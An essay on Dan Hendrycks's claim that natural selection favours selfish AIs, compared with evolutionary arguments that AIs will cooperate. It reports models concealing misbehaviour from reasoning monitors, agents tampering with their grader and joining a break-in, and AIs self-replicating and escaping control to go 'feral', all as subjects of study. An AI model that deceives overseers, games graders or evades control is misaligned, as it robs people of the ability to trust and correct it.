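# Dan Hendrycks's "Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans" and the claim that AIs will evolve to cooperate

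## What did the evolutionary optimists claim, and what does Hendrycks claim instead?

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, argued that competition among companies, militaries and AI systems acts on AIs much as natural selection acts on animals, and that the AIs it favours will spread to the detriment of humans. Some years earlier, the computer scientist J. Storrs Hall had started from a similar premise but reached a much more optimistic conclusion. He claimed that evolution would preserve the traits that make machines moral, and that people would eventually have to learn their ethics from AIs. Both arguments use terms from biology and game theory whose everyday meanings tend to mislead readers.

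### The terms

Natural selection is the process by which variants that leave more copies become more common in a population. It requires variation, some retention of traits from one version to the next, and differences in how fast variants spread, but it does not require genes. Hendrycks gives the example of web browsers. Users abandoned Microsoft's Internet Explorer for Google's Chrome, and Microsoft eventually built its next browser, Edge, on the technology that underlies Chrome, so Chrome's design now spreads through a rival's product. Fitness here means how much people or other machines copy a system, imitate it or keep it in use, so an AI can be fit without being good.

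Hendrycks calls anything "selfish" if it tends to spread its own information at the expense of others, whether or not it intends to. One of his examples is the lancet liver fluke, a parasite that, without intending any harm, takes over an ant and makes it climb a blade of grass, where a grazing animal will eat them both. Similarly, Hendrycks holds that an AI that automates a task and leaves a person jobless has often behaved selfishly, even if the AI has no idea what a person is. This definition covers dull office software as well as systems that scheme against their owners, so showing that AIs will be selfish in this sense does not show that they will be dangerous.

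In the evolutionary sense, altruism means increasing another's propagation while reducing one's own. A worker bee that dies stinging an intruder is an altruist. But the bee shares much of its genetic information with the queen and its siblings, so the sting looks selfish when judged by whether it helps that information spread. Hendrycks uses this shift in viewpoint to justify generally calling an AI selfish if it makes sacrifices for other AIs but none for humans.

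Cooperation, unlike altruism, means acting for joint benefit, and even a thoroughly selfish agent will do that when it is in its own interest. The optimists therefore don't need machines to be altruists, only for decent behaviour to be in the machines' interest.

### Why cheats can lose

The standard model of the problem is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or cheat without knowing what the other will do. Suppose each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheat gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Cheating is better whatever the other player does, because it earns 5 points instead of 3 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a cheat. So two players who think it through will both cheat and get 1 point each, although they would have gotten 3 each by cooperating.

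Repeating the game changes this. The political scientist Robert Axelrod ran tournaments in which small computer programs played the game against one another, and the programs that scored well had more copies in the next generation. Hall, whose argument relies heavily on these tournaments, describes how populations of cooperators emerged over time, although cheating remained the better move in any single game. One successful program was tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies its partner's previous move in each later round.

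Matches of ten rounds with the payoffs above show how that can happen. Two tit-for-tat players earn 30 points each, and two constant cheats earn 10 each. When a cheat meets tit-for-tat, the cheat gains 5 points in the first round and 1 in each of the other nine, and so wins by 14 to 9. If players meet at random in a population where a share *p* plays tit-for-tat, a tit-for-tat player averages 30*p* + 9(1 − *p*) points and a cheat averages 14*p* + 10(1 − *p*). Tit-for-tat players average more than cheats when *p* is above 1/17, or about 6 per cent, so they multiply above that share and die out below it.

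### Hall's moral ladder

Hall first made his case in the essay *Ethics for Machines* (2000). He reworked it for a December 2006 lecture of the same name and for *The Age of Virtuous Machines*, a chapter of his book *Beyond AI* (2007).

Hall begins with ordinary engineering, where steam engines gave way to better steam engines, then to petrol engines and jets, because engineers copied the designs that worked and dropped the rest. This is a kind of evolution in which people do the selecting and machines are selected only for working better. Hall argues that this changes once AIs help to design their successors. An AI with a motive to get its own ideas into the next generation will have an advantage over one that faithfully passes on a human's notion of what is good. From that point there is "a strong evolutionary force towards self-interest in machines". Hall treats this as something that will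 happen and that people should plan for.

Self-interested machines that deal with one another repeatedly are in the same position as Axelrod's programs. Hall drew a lesson from the tournaments that he called the moral ladder. The strategy that does well in a given population is often slightly nicer than the population's average. As it spreads, the average rises, and a still nicer strategy can take hold. Niceness has to increase in small steps. If the nice strategies of a late generation are put back among the early ones, in Hall's words, "they get eaten alive", as one would expect from the 6 per cent threshold. An AI, however, need not learn this by cheating and suffering for it. It can read the game theory, conclude that its best policy is to be a little nicer than everyone around it, and look for others that have concluded the same.

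Such an AI might not stay that way while it rewrote itself. In Hall's simplified picture, a mind has a world model that predicts what each action would lead to and a utility function that scores the predictions. The AI can correct its world model by testing it against events, but it can test its utility function only against the one it already has, and after enough growth its old standards may no longer fit its new understanding of the world. Hall also didn't trust special rules to protect people. In the 2000 essay, he wrote that machines cleverer than their makers would find the loopholes and would quickly throw out any ethical theory that humans had obviously rigged in their own favour. He wanted evolutionary invariants, which are traits that survive competition and self-modification because they are useful to the machine itself.

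Hall lists five traits that he expects to last. Self-interest will last because selection produces it, and he thinks it is a better trait than it sounds. A community can reward or punish a self-interested creature, but it is hard to punish one that does not care what happens to it. The love of knowledge will last because knowledge helps with any goal. A long planning horizon will last for a similar reason. Early chess programs that looked only a move or so ahead would take a pawn with the queen and then lose the queen, and a machine that has learned to look further ahead has no reason to stop. Hall adds that looking further ahead also favours honesty among intelligent neighbours, since they are more likely to detect and punish cheating.

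The fourth invariant is an understanding of the moral ladder itself. No AI that had this understanding would consider losing it an improvement. The last is guaranteed trustworthiness. An AI could publish the source code of its utility function, so that others could check its goals without access to all its knowledge. AIs able to do this could form partnerships quickly, without the mutual suspicion that slows people down, and Hall expects them to keep such a valuable ability. Given such a start, he thought it reasonable to expect that within fifty years AIs would be "the only really moral creatures", with humans a few rungs below.

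All five reasons depend on a trait persisting because it is useful to the AI that has it. They are good reasons as far as they go, but an AI could love knowledge, plan for centuries and give completely reliable guarantees to other AIs while offering humans none. Hall's argument that AIs will cooperate with humans too relies on comparative advantage, the economic principle that trade can benefit both sides even when one of them is better at everything. He imagines a worker who can make eight widgets or four "doohickeys" in an hour, and a neighbour, Joe, who can make one of either. In an eight-hour day, the worker makes 64 widgets and Joe makes 8 doohickeys, and they trade 12 widgets for the 8 doohickeys. The trade saves the worker half an hour of labour and Joe four hours. Hall concludes that AIs will still gain from trading with people, however productive the AIs become.

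The arithmetic is right, but it leaves out the possibility that the skilled worker might prefer to have Joe's workshop. Hall himself gives grounds for this worry a few pages earlier, where he observes that any two agents with different goals would each rather control a given resource than let the other use it. He also concedes that AIs could differ in ability much more than humans do, and that this "could negate the evolutionary pressure to reciprocal altruism". In the 2000 essay, he predicted that if people left AIs to evolve consciences unaided, many societies of AIs would arise and most would destroy themselves by fighting before sound morals took hold. He advised building in the conscience from the beginning.

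### Waser, Kornai and two objections

Others reached similar conclusions while relying less on biology. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (2015), Sotala and Yampolskiy's survey of proposals for making artificial general intelligence (AGI) safe, reports Mark Waser's view that sufficiently intelligent minds will become altruistic and cooperative, partly for game-theoretic reasons. Waser would let an AI form its own goals, as long as it cooperated and left everyone else free to pursue theirs.

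In *Bounding the impact of AGI* (2014), the mathematical linguist András Kornai built on the philosopher Alan Gewirth's argument that anyone who acts on purpose and reasons consistently must respect other agents' rights to freedom and well-being as well as their own. Kornai reasoned that if somebody could turn that argument into a formal proof, no AI could escape it, just as no AI can square the circle with ruler and compass. Sotala and Yampolskiy also draw from his work the claim that AGIs that violated the principle would lose out to those that kept it. Kornai acknowledged that AIs might not recognise humans as agents of the protected kind, and that agents that contradict themselves, as people often do, seem to get along well enough. He continued with this approach in slides from April 2025, *Ultrafinitism and epistemic limitations*, suggesting that it would not be hard to turn a language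 model into an agent that sets its own goals, and that such an agent submits to Gewirth's principle by declaring itself an agent.

Sotala and Yampolskiy raised two objections that apply to all of these arguments. First, honest reciprocity does worse in evolutionary terms than what they call Machiavellian tit-for-tat, which means appearing cooperative when that brings a benefit and acting selfishly when nobody can retaliate. The ten-round match supports this, since a player that cooperates with tit-for-tat for nine rounds and cheats in the tenth finishes with 32 points instead of 30. Hall has at least the outline of an answer, because a machine with a published utility function would have difficulty hiding such a plan.

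He has no comparable answer to their other objection, which is that tit-for-tat works between players of roughly equal power, each able to hurt the other. An AGI far stronger than most humans might have no interest in treating them well, and a group of AGIs could cooperate faithfully among themselves while exploiting people together. Even the pressure to be transparent would last only while an AGI needed others more than they needed it. Sotala and Yampolskiy cite psychological research in which people who feel powerful devalue those with less power, ignore social norms more often and feel less compassion for others' suffering. AIs need not share these human vices, but the research counts against any claim that evolved cooperators go on cooperating once they no longer have to. Sotala and Yampolskiy concluded that evolutionary invariants might not even secure human survival.

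### Hendrycks's thesis

Hendrycks argues from two premises. The first is that natural selection may be a dominant force in AI development, because competition and power-seeking will weaken the safety measures people use to steer that development. The second is that evolution by natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour. He concludes that the most influential AIs will probably be selfish, and that the future will belong to systems with little interest in human values. By his reasoning, a few careful developers cannot prevent this, because others will build less altruistic agents and outcompete them. Hendrycks qualifies the first premise with "may" in the paper, but in the slides for a lecture of the same name he writes that natural selection "will dominate" the choice of the most influential AIs.

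Hendrycks illustrates the process with an invented story. Companies adopt AIs for routine work, then for larger decisions, because the AIs are cheaper and more reliable than staff. After months without an error, people stop checking the AIs' work. Each firm sets its own goals for its agents and rules about what they must not do, and some firms choose looser rules than others. One firm tells its agent never to break the law, while a competitor tells its agent not to get caught. Hendrycks expects the second agent to do better in general because it has more options, and rivals then copy it. It may seldom break the law, but it can do so when a crime would be useful and unlikely to be detected.

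The lax agent can do everything the strict agent can, so by the company's own measure its best option is never worse and is occasionally better. This assumes that customers, partners and regulators treat the two agents alike. Hall would object that an agent that can prove it will never cheat receives offers that a potential cheat does not, which makes a strict rule an advantage. Who is right depends on how well outsiders can inspect the agents. Hendrycks is writing about systems that even their makers do not fully understand, and as long as that is true, the lax agent has the advantage.

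Hall and Hendrycks both think evolution will act on AIs whether or not anybody wants it to, and both expect it to favour self-interest. Hendrycks even finds it reasonable to expect reciprocity within a community of AIs. They disagree about what this means for humans. Hall thinks a community that includes humans can use a machine's self-interest to keep it in check. Hendrycks thinks this will fail because advanced AIs will want very little that people can give or withhold. Hall also thinks greater intelligence lets a machine see that honesty is in its interest, whereas Hendrycks thinks it makes the machine better at deceiving its overseers.

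So Hall would give machines good traits and trust selection to preserve them, while Hendrycks wants people to counteract selection itself. Bostrom (2004) anticipated Hendrycks's position in *The future of human evolution*. He described scenarios where unchecked evolution keeps producing complex and intelligent forms of organisation but gradually eliminates every kind of being that humans care about. Under some conditions, he argued, the only remedy would be a globally coordinated policy to change which traits make future intelligent life fit.

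Hendrycks cites two other works by Bostrom but not that one, and his 87 references include nothing by Hall or Waser. He examines the claim that altruistic AIs would be fitter than selfish ones, so he addresses their type of argument, but he doesn't reply to either of them directly.

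## Does natural selection act on AIs, or do their makers breed them?

The evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin set out three requirements for natural selection: variation, retention and differences in fitness. Hendrycks finds all three in languages, car designs and musical genres, and argues that AIs meet them too.

### How AIs meet Lewontin's conditions

Hendrycks expects variation because he expects many AIs, rather than a single one that escapes from a laboratory and takes over almost overnight. Armies, companies and private users need different things and will adapt their models accordingly. Groups of differing models also tend to make fewer errors than any one model, which gives developers a reason to keep several. Hendrycks argues that this benefit of diversity would not give AIs a reason to keep humans around, just as adding toddlers to a jury of adults would not make it wiser.

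Retention is even easier to find. Developers carry code over from one version to the next, and a team that trains a new model from scratch still reuses the architectures, datasets and training environments that worked before. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws heavily on Hendrycks's paper, adds that developers already base their next models on their most successful ones, and that rivals imitate those models. Retention continues even when progress is fast, because AIs that change beyond recognition within a year have gone through many generations in that year, each close to the one before.

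AIs differ in fitness, since people adopt some more than others, usually because they are cheaper or more accurate. Hendrycks worries that less welcome traits can have the same effect. An AI that only seems useful may sell as well as one that is. Trainers who reward the answers they believe are true will reward an AI for agreeing with them when they are wrong. And a firm is more likely to keep running an AI that its daily work depends on than one that is easy to switch off.

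For now, people do all this selecting. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) compares training a single model to the growth of one organism. In this analogy, natural selection happens when developers, consumers and regulators use, copy or ban a model.

Hendrycks thinks AIs are certain to evolve because the conditions are so easy to meet, and that only the intensity of the evolution is in doubt. Fast adaptation, a large variety of AIs, and fierce economic or international competition would make it intense. He points out that a human generation takes decades, whereas AIs that rewrite their own code could go through millions of generations in one human lifetime. He says anyone who considers natural selection negligible should argue that adaptation will be slow, AIs few, and competition weak.

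### Selection and correction

There is another way for selection to fail, which is that somebody keeps undoing its work. The Price equation, which Hendrycks cites as the formal basis for Lewontin's conditions, has a separate term for this. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, derives it in essentially this form:

Δz̄ = Cov(f / f̄, z) + Σ s(z′ − z)

Here z is the value of a trait, f is fitness, and a bar marks an average over the population. The left side is the change in the average trait from one generation to the next. The covariance is the selection term, which is positive when agents with more of the trait leave more copies. The last term measures how far copies differ from their originals, where z′ is the average trait among an agent type's copies and s is that type's share of all copies.

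In an invented population, half the agents are lax, like the one in Hendrycks's story whose only rule is not to get caught, and half are strict. Companies make 1.1 copies of each lax agent per generation and one copy of each strict agent. A hundred agents leave 55 lax copies and 50 strict ones, so the lax share rises from 50 per cent to 52.4 per cent. If all copies are faithful, the last term is zero and the lax share keeps rising, passing 90 per cent in the 24th generation.

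Now suppose developers make a fraction *c* of the lax copies strict in each generation. Each lax agent then leaves 1.1(1 − *c*) lax copies, while each strict agent leaves one strict copy, so laxness dies out once *c* passes about 9.1 per cent. Developers who corrected one lax copy in ten would therefore overcome a 10 per cent advantage in copying, even though that advantage is large. Below the threshold, the lax share settles at 1 − 11*c*.

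In an appendix, Hendrycks gives a more exact version of the conditions for natural selection, taken from the philosopher of biology Peter Godfrey-Smith, which requires copies to retain variation "without developmental bias". Developers who correct their models introduce just that kind of bias. So the conditions show that there will be selection pressure on AIs, but not that it will outweigh the developers' corrections.

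### Dogs, aircraft and reactors

In *The Selfish Machine?* (2025), the philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept that AIs meet Lewontin's conditions but deny that selfishness follows, because very different processes can meet those conditions. They use Godfrey-Smith's idea of "Darwinian spaces", which places each evolving population along several dimensions, such as how faithfully its members copy themselves and how smoothly fitness changes as designs change. Most animals are near the fully Darwinian corner, while empires are far from it because they grow and compete but have no clear offspring.

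AI development also differs from typical natural selection. Companies borrow ideas from their rivals, so lineages mix instead of branching separately, and engineers can replace a whole design at once, whereas mutations mostly make small changes. For Boudry and Friederich, the most important difference is that people with foresight decide which AIs to copy. They compare this with domestication, which biologists usually define as human control over reproduction. Breeders have killed dogs that attacked people, or kept them from mating, and many breeds are now meek and obedient. That process meets all of Lewontin's conditions and has produced the opposite of selfishness. AIs are domesticated in the same sense, since OpenAI chose to develop GPT-5 as GPT-4's successor. Boudry and Friederich add that domesticated AIs could still be dangerous, since people have bred dogs to fight and an army could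 breed lethal AIs.

They object that Hendrycks uses two definitions of natural selection. He uses the minimal one to show that AIs undergo it, then draws his conclusions from the blind kind that shaped lions and liver flukes. This is a fair criticism of his animal examples, but it doesn't address his main reason for expecting the breeders to fail, which is that they compete with one another.

Boudry and Friederich answer that competition has made other dangerous technologies safer. Airlines compete hard, and flying has become much safer because passengers care about safety. The Lockerbie bombing of 1988 revealed serious security failures at Pan Am, and the legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Some critics predicted that competition would erode safety standards in nuclear power, but nuclear power became one of the safest energy sources per unit of energy produced. Hendrycks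 also cites aviation, but to argue for regulation. He notes that deaths on US commercial flights fell by 95 per cent in two decades under an agency that has to approve new aircraft before they enter service.

Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that AIs differ from reactors. Regulators can list the main ways a reactor fails, whereas a general-purpose AI could do harm in countless ways. Engineers also understand reactors far better than deep-learning systems. Boudry and Friederich reply that breeders worked for millennia without knowing anything about genes, and that their crops sometimes turned poisonous. But people soon find out if a potato is poisonous, and a bad trait that nobody notices is a harder case for domestication.

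### What the breeder cannot see

Hendrycks's appendix gives several reasons why artificial selection may not help. Developers may be free in principle to choose any trait, but in practice they choose whatever keeps their company competitive. Hendrycks concludes that nearly all industrial AI development already proceeds by natural selection. Correction may also come too late, because he expects people to depend on some AIs as they do on the internet, which nobody can shut down and rebuild with a more secure design. An agent that understands its situation can also hide the traits its makers are trying to remove.

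Boudry and Friederich consider the argument that AIs could hide their selfishness circular. An agent that hides its selfishness is already selfish, so the argument doesn't show how selection made it selfish. On a Darwinian account, deception would have to build up over many generations without developers noticing and reacting, and Boudry and Friederich know of no good reason to expect that.

If developers in the invented population correct 20 per cent of the lax copies they can see, but can see only 30 per cent of them, then *c* is 6 per cent and the lax share settles near 34 per cent. The same correction rate would eliminate laxness if they could see every lax copy. This assumes that visibility is random. If it is inherited, an agent whose laxness shows leaves 0.88 lax copies per generation and one whose laxness doesn't show leaves 1.1, so the visible kind disappears and the hidden kind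 takes over. No agent intends to deceive anyone, and none needs to start out selfish beyond having a loose rule.

The result does depend on developers never learning to look in new places, and Boudry believes they do learn. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* (May 2026), he argued that AI companies invariably respond to deceptive behaviour by retraining their models, so deception lowers a model's fitness. He was responding to *Evolvable AI*, an April 2026 article by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, two biologists and an AI researcher. They distinguish "breeder" scenarios, where humans control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, where selection arises without humans, and they consider breeder scenarios less safe than they sound. By Boudry's account, they argue that people bred animals for traits such as milk or fur, which made no difference to control, but are breeding AIs for intelligence,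 which narrows the gap in intelligence that keeps the breeder in charge. Even if a company selects for docility, the platforms that use its models may select for holding users' attention or getting past filters.

Boudry replies that selection by many people still counts as breeding, since thousands of farmers produced the medieval crop varieties without a central plan. He thinks a diversity of aims makes it less likely that all AIs will end up selfish. If a company breeds an AI to be addictive, he blames the harm on human greed, as with cigarettes. The dispute is partly about words, because such an AI is selfish by Hendrycks's definition whoever is to blame, and it harms its users whether or not a person chose the trait.

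In their *Reply to Boudry* (July 2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry returned to what breeders can observe. They argued that developers can judge complex AIs only by their outward behaviour, which makes rare but catastrophic failures hard to test for. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry agreed and repeated that dog breeders had always been in the same position. He also made the stronger claim that a deployed language model's spread does not depend on whether it deceives anyone. If he is right, selection does not favour deception.

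### Cowen's request for a model

In *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, a post on Marginal Revolution, the economist Tyler Cowen asked why Hendrycks had drawn such extreme conclusions from verbal arguments when economics and evolutionary biology are both full of formal models. Cowen wanted a model with two assumptions. The first was that people will, at least early on, copy and recommend the AIs that please them, and he doubted that many people want a ruthless assistant. The second was that people can use the kind of contract that gives an employee a reason to do what the employer wants. If AIs shirked altogether, people might stop investing in them, which would also be selection.

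Researchers have since built several models of AI evolution. *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (2026) treats benchmark scores as the selection pressure, since AIs with high scores attract more users and so leave more descendants. Harris assumes that AIs design their successors, as Hall predicted they would, while humans decide how much computing power each line of descent receives. Fitness can fall in this model, as it does when each program's only successor is worse than itself. But if fitness has an upper limit and every AI has some minimum chance of founding a line of programs just like itself, fitness converges on the highest reachable value.

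Harris's result on deception is the important one for Cowen's first assumption. Harris shows that if fooling human evaluators adds to an AI's fitness on top of its real usefulness, evolution selects for both deception and usefulness. People do get AIs that please them, but partly because the AIs have fooled them. The model also bears on Boudry and Friederich's suggestion that self-improving AIs would plan their own evolution and so escape blind selection. In Harris's model, AIs do all the designing, but selection still determines which designers' descendants fill the population.

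The model in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) is closer to Cowen's contracts. An aligned AI uses some of its resources to serve humans, while a self-directed one uses all of them to copy itself. Serving humans gives no advantage if every AI shares the benefits of a richer humanity, including those that did nothing for it. But it can give an advantage when AIs that share software or hardware all fail together and people choose to restore the ones that helped them. This works only if people identify the helpful AIs accurately enough and the AIs are not too good at restoring themselves.

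Lo and Zhao also examine what happens when people restrict AIs they judge to be self-directed. If that judgement is imperfect, genuine compliance prevails only when penalties are neither too weak nor too strong. Weak penalties do not deter non-compliance, and strong ones can make faking compliance or evading control more advantageous than complying. Developers therefore cannot simply raise *c* by punishing harder. Any alignment they establish this way gradually erodes after they lift the restrictions, unless people keep rewarding it.

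### What competition did to two language models

The models show what would follow if deceiving people were advantageous. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, ran an experiment that bears on whether it is. They had two small open-weight language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news stories. A simulated audience of 20 personas, played by another language model, chose between two versions of each text. El and Zou then trained the two models on the versions that most of the audience preferred. In a second method, called text feedback, they also trained the models to predict what the audience members thought of each version. A separate language model checked the texts for harmful content before and after training.

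These are the results for text feedback. The gain is the trained model's win rate against its untrained self, minus 50 percentage points.

| Task and model | Gain | Harmful content | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 0.52 | Misrepresentation | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales, Llama | 5.93 | Misrepresentation | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections, Qwen | 3.04 | Disinformation | 5.70% | 7.23% |
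| Elections, Llama | 4.87 | Disinformation | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media, Qwen | 7.51 | Disinformation | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media, Llama | 2.43 | Disinformation | 7.78% | 5.53% |

El and Zou also measured populist rhetoric in the campaign statements and encouragement of unsafe behaviour in the posts. Across both training methods, harmful content rose in 18 of 20 comparisons, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. One trained model advertised a watch case as silicone when the product description did not mention the material. Human participants, like the simulated customers, preferred the trained Llama's sales texts to the untrained model's, choosing them in 520 of 925 comparisons.

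In this experiment, the audience picked the texts it liked, training reinforced the winning texts, and false claims became more common even though nobody chose dishonesty. This is Hendrycks's mechanism on a small scale. It counts against Boudry's claim that a model's success doesn't depend on deceiving anyone, at least where developers train on the texts that win customers. Developers could check those texts for false claims before training on them, but El and Zou did not test that.

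However, winning and lying are less closely linked than the name "Moloch's Bargain" suggests. With the simpler training method, Qwen's sales pitches gained only 0.08 points, yet misrepresentation rose from 0.91 to 1.43 per cent. Such a small gain can hardly have required the extra misrepresentation, which may be a side effect of the training. Llama's posts became both more popular and more accurate. The best-known figures, a 6.3 per cent gain in sales and a 14 per cent rise in deceptive marketing, appear together in the paper's abstract but come from different training methods.

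Lo and Zhao cite two cases that concern hiding more directly. Baker and colleagues (2025) penalised reasoning models for misbehaviour that showed up in their written reasoning, and under strong pressure the models concealed the misbehaviour instead of giving it up. The same happened in the invented population when visibility was inherited. In 2026, during a capabilities test at OpenAI, about 1,200 AI agents directed much of their activity at understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them. About 700 of them took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The episode isn't evidence of evolution, because it doesn't show whether later models inherited the habit. But it does weaken Harris's tentative proposal to base an AI's reproduction on objective tests instead of human judgement, since an agent that can tamper with the grader can cheat on an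 objective test too.

### Going feral

Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that highly intelligent AIs would probably evolve to seek dominance and resist being switched off if they copied themselves without supervision and competed for computing power and money. Such AIs would be like animals that "go feral" when they escape human control and choose their own mates. Boudry now thinks that some AIs are bound to go feral eventually, by accident or because somebody releases them on purpose. He also accepts a warning from Müller and his co-authors that trying to wipe out such AIs would favour the ones that are hardest to destroy, much as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria.

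Boudry does not expect a catastrophe from this. Computer viruses and the people who fight them have been in an arms race for decades without a truly disastrous outcome, and he expects well-behaved AIs to help hunt down the feral ones. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because the feral AIs he has in mind would change on their own, while many computer viruses change only when a person rewrites them.

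How soon this could happen depends on whether AIs can already reproduce on their own. Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems replicated themselves without explicit prompting, and others in which they made unauthorised copies of themselves by exploiting weaknesses in the computers that hosted them. Müller and colleagues acknowledge that evolution did not produce these abilities. For a population of such copies to evolve without breeders, the copies would also have to differ in ways they pass on to their own copies, and survive long enough for the differences to matter.

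## Would selection make AIs cooperate with humans?

Natural selection can produce cooperation. Vampire bats regurgitate blood for members of their group that failed to feed that night, and sterile worker ants spend their lives serving a queen. Hendrycks himself discusses such cases because they suggest that selection could also make AIs kind to people.

*Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation* (Nowak, 2006) describes when selection can favour cooperation. In its basic model, a cooperator gives up fitness *c* to increase someone else's fitness by *b*, while a defector does neither. If everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else, defectors do better than cooperators and eventually replace them, even though a population of cooperators would be fitter as a whole. Cooperation therefore needs another mechanism, and Nowak describes five. Hendrycks examines four of them and thinks each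 will fail to sustain cooperation between AIs and humans.

### Returning favours

Direct reciprocity means helping someone who may help you later. It can evolve only if *w* > *c*/*b*, where *w* is the probability that the same two individuals will meet again.

Suppose helping a human sets an AI back 1 unit, and each meeting has a 0.9 chance of leading to another, which makes ten meetings on average. If the human's help is worth 5 to the AI, *c*/*b* is 0.2, which is less than 0.9. With a human who plays tit-for-tat, the AI then gains 4 per meeting by cooperating, or 40 on average, whereas by cheating it would gain 5 once and nothing afterwards. If the human's help is worth only 1, *c*/*b* is 1, which is more than 0.9. Cooperating then gains the AI nothing, and cheating gains it 1. The human's help has to be worth more than about 1.11 for the AI to gain more by cooperating than by cheating.

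Hendrycks thinks reciprocity might work while AIs are about as capable as people, but that far more capable AIs would get little from cooperating with humans. People likewise get little from cooperating with ravens, so they rarely do it. Nowak's account supports him, since direct reciprocity requires both sides to be able to give help that is worth more to the receiver than what the giver gives up.

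Mistakes make things worse for the weaker side. Under strict tit-for-tat, one accidental defection sets off a long series of retaliations, so selection can favour a more generous version that forgives a defection with probability 1 − *c*/*b*. In the example, the AI would forgive 80 per cent of human lapses when human help is worth 5, but only 10 per cent when it is worth 1.11. But people currently supply AIs with electricity, chips and permission to run, and human help is worth a great deal to AIs as long as they can't get these any other way.

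Indirect reciprocity works through reputation, because people who see somebody being helpful are more willing to help that person later. It can favor cooperation only if *q* > *c*/*b*, where *q* is the probability of knowing someone's reputation. Hendrycks rejects this mechanism together with direct reciprocity, because humans would have little to give in return. But with indirect reciprocity the reward comes from third parties, and Hendrycks doesn't consider the possibility that other AIs would reward an AI for treating powerless people well.

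It is not clear why other AIs would reward cooperation with humans, though. Vallinder and Hughes (2024) explain in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* that the norms that keep reputation-based cooperation stable allow members to refuse help to anyone with a bad reputation. If AIs judged others by how much they contribute, people with little to contribute would have a bad reputation.

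### Relatives, groups and neighbours

Kin selection favours helping relatives, who are likely to carry the same genes. Under Hamilton's rule, it favours helping when *r* > *c*/*b*, where *r* is relatedness (the probability of sharing a gene), *c* is the helper's loss and *b* is the relative's gain. Relatedness is 1/2 for brothers and 1/8 for cousins, which is why the biologist J. B. S. Haldane joked that he would jump into a river to save two brothers or eight cousins.

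Hendrycks states this rule backwards. He writes that kin selection happens only when the cost-benefit ratio is greater than relatedness, which would make altruism easiest between strangers. His conclusion still follows from the correct rule. Relatedness between a human and an AI is close to zero, so selection would favor hardly any sacrifice for a human. Relatedness between two identical copies of an AI is 1, so selection favors helping whenever the benefit exceeds the cost. Hendrycks adds that humans are much more closely related to cows than to AIs, and that nobody would want AIs to treat people as people treat cows.

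Hamilton's rule depends on whether the recipient of help carries the trait that caused the help. Even if language models inherit a lot from people by learning from human writing, saving a person's life does not in itself make more copies of the model that saved them.

Group selection can favour cooperation when groups of cooperators grow faster and displace other groups. In Nowak's model, this requires *b*/*c* > 1 + *n*/*m*, where *b* is the benefit of cooperation, *c* is its cost, *n* is the maximum group size and *m* is the number of groups. The benefit must be more than 1.5 times the cost with 20 groups of at most 10 members, and more than 3 times with 10 groups of at most 20. Hendrycks argues that groups of AIs and humans would lose to groups of AIs alone unless the humans added something. He also points out that group selection tends to make animals kind to their own group and vicious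 to others, as chimpanzees are.

Hendrycks omits one mechanism, network reciprocity. When individuals deal only with their neighbours, cooperators can survive by forming clusters if *b*/*c* > *k*, where *k* is the average number of neighbours. This requires neither memory nor reputation. The omission only slightly weakens his argument, because clusters survive when their members help one another, so people would again need something to offer.

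### Cooperation that leaves humans out

Hendrycks accepts that these mechanisms may work well among AIs. Copies of one model are close relatives, and AIs could deal with one another often and keep track of reputations. Hall would take this as good news, but Hendrycks does not, because AIs that help only one another are still selfish by his definition. He expects the mechanisms to backfire because people would have to compete with a group of cooperating AIs.

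Therefore, only evidence about how AIs treat people can count against Hendrycks's thesis, not evidence about whether AIs cooperate or fight with each other.

In a December 2025 talk, published as *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values* (2026), the AI researcher Beren Millidge argued for the optimistic side. Millidge argued that human kindness and anger at cheats both came from fierce competition, because groups that cooperate beat individuals who don't. The conditions for this include roughly equal power, repeated dealings, a memory for past behaviour, and minds too limited to calculate in every case whether cheating would benefit them. Cooperation can still emerge when power is unequal, since an AI stronger than any one rival can still lose to a coalition.

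Millidge thinks AIs could cooperate much better than humans, because they could exchange mental states directly, read each other's code and even merge. Humans have to use language, which leaves them "sitting on the sidelines", though Millidge hopes brain-computer interfaces will let them take part. So even if competition produces good values, as Millidge argues, humans may still be left out unless technology makes them more like AIs.

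### Would smarter AIs be more moral?

AIs might also treat people well because they had worked out that it was right. The philosopher Peter Singer argues in *The Expanding Circle* that people have gradually extended moral concern from their families and tribes to other nations and races. Perhaps more intelligent AIs would extend it further. Hendrycks replies that nobody should rely on this without being confident of three premises:

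- Moral claims can be true or false, and reason can discover which. Hendrycks considers the arguments for this view inconclusive.
- The true moral claims would be good for humans if AIs applied them. A utilitarian AI, aiming to maximise pleasure, might replace humans with AIs that need less space and energy. A Kantian AI would not kill people or lie to them, but might not care whether they flourish. An AI that favoured whatever rules people would choose without knowing their own place in society might not count humans as members of that society.
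- AIs that know what is right will do it. People often know what is right and do something else.

If each of the three premises independently has an 80 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all three are true is only 51 per cent. Hendrycks's doubts are a good reason not to rely on moral progress among AIs to protect humanity's future. But they don't show that such progress is unlikely, and his examples of harmful moral codes are guesses about what AIs might conclude.

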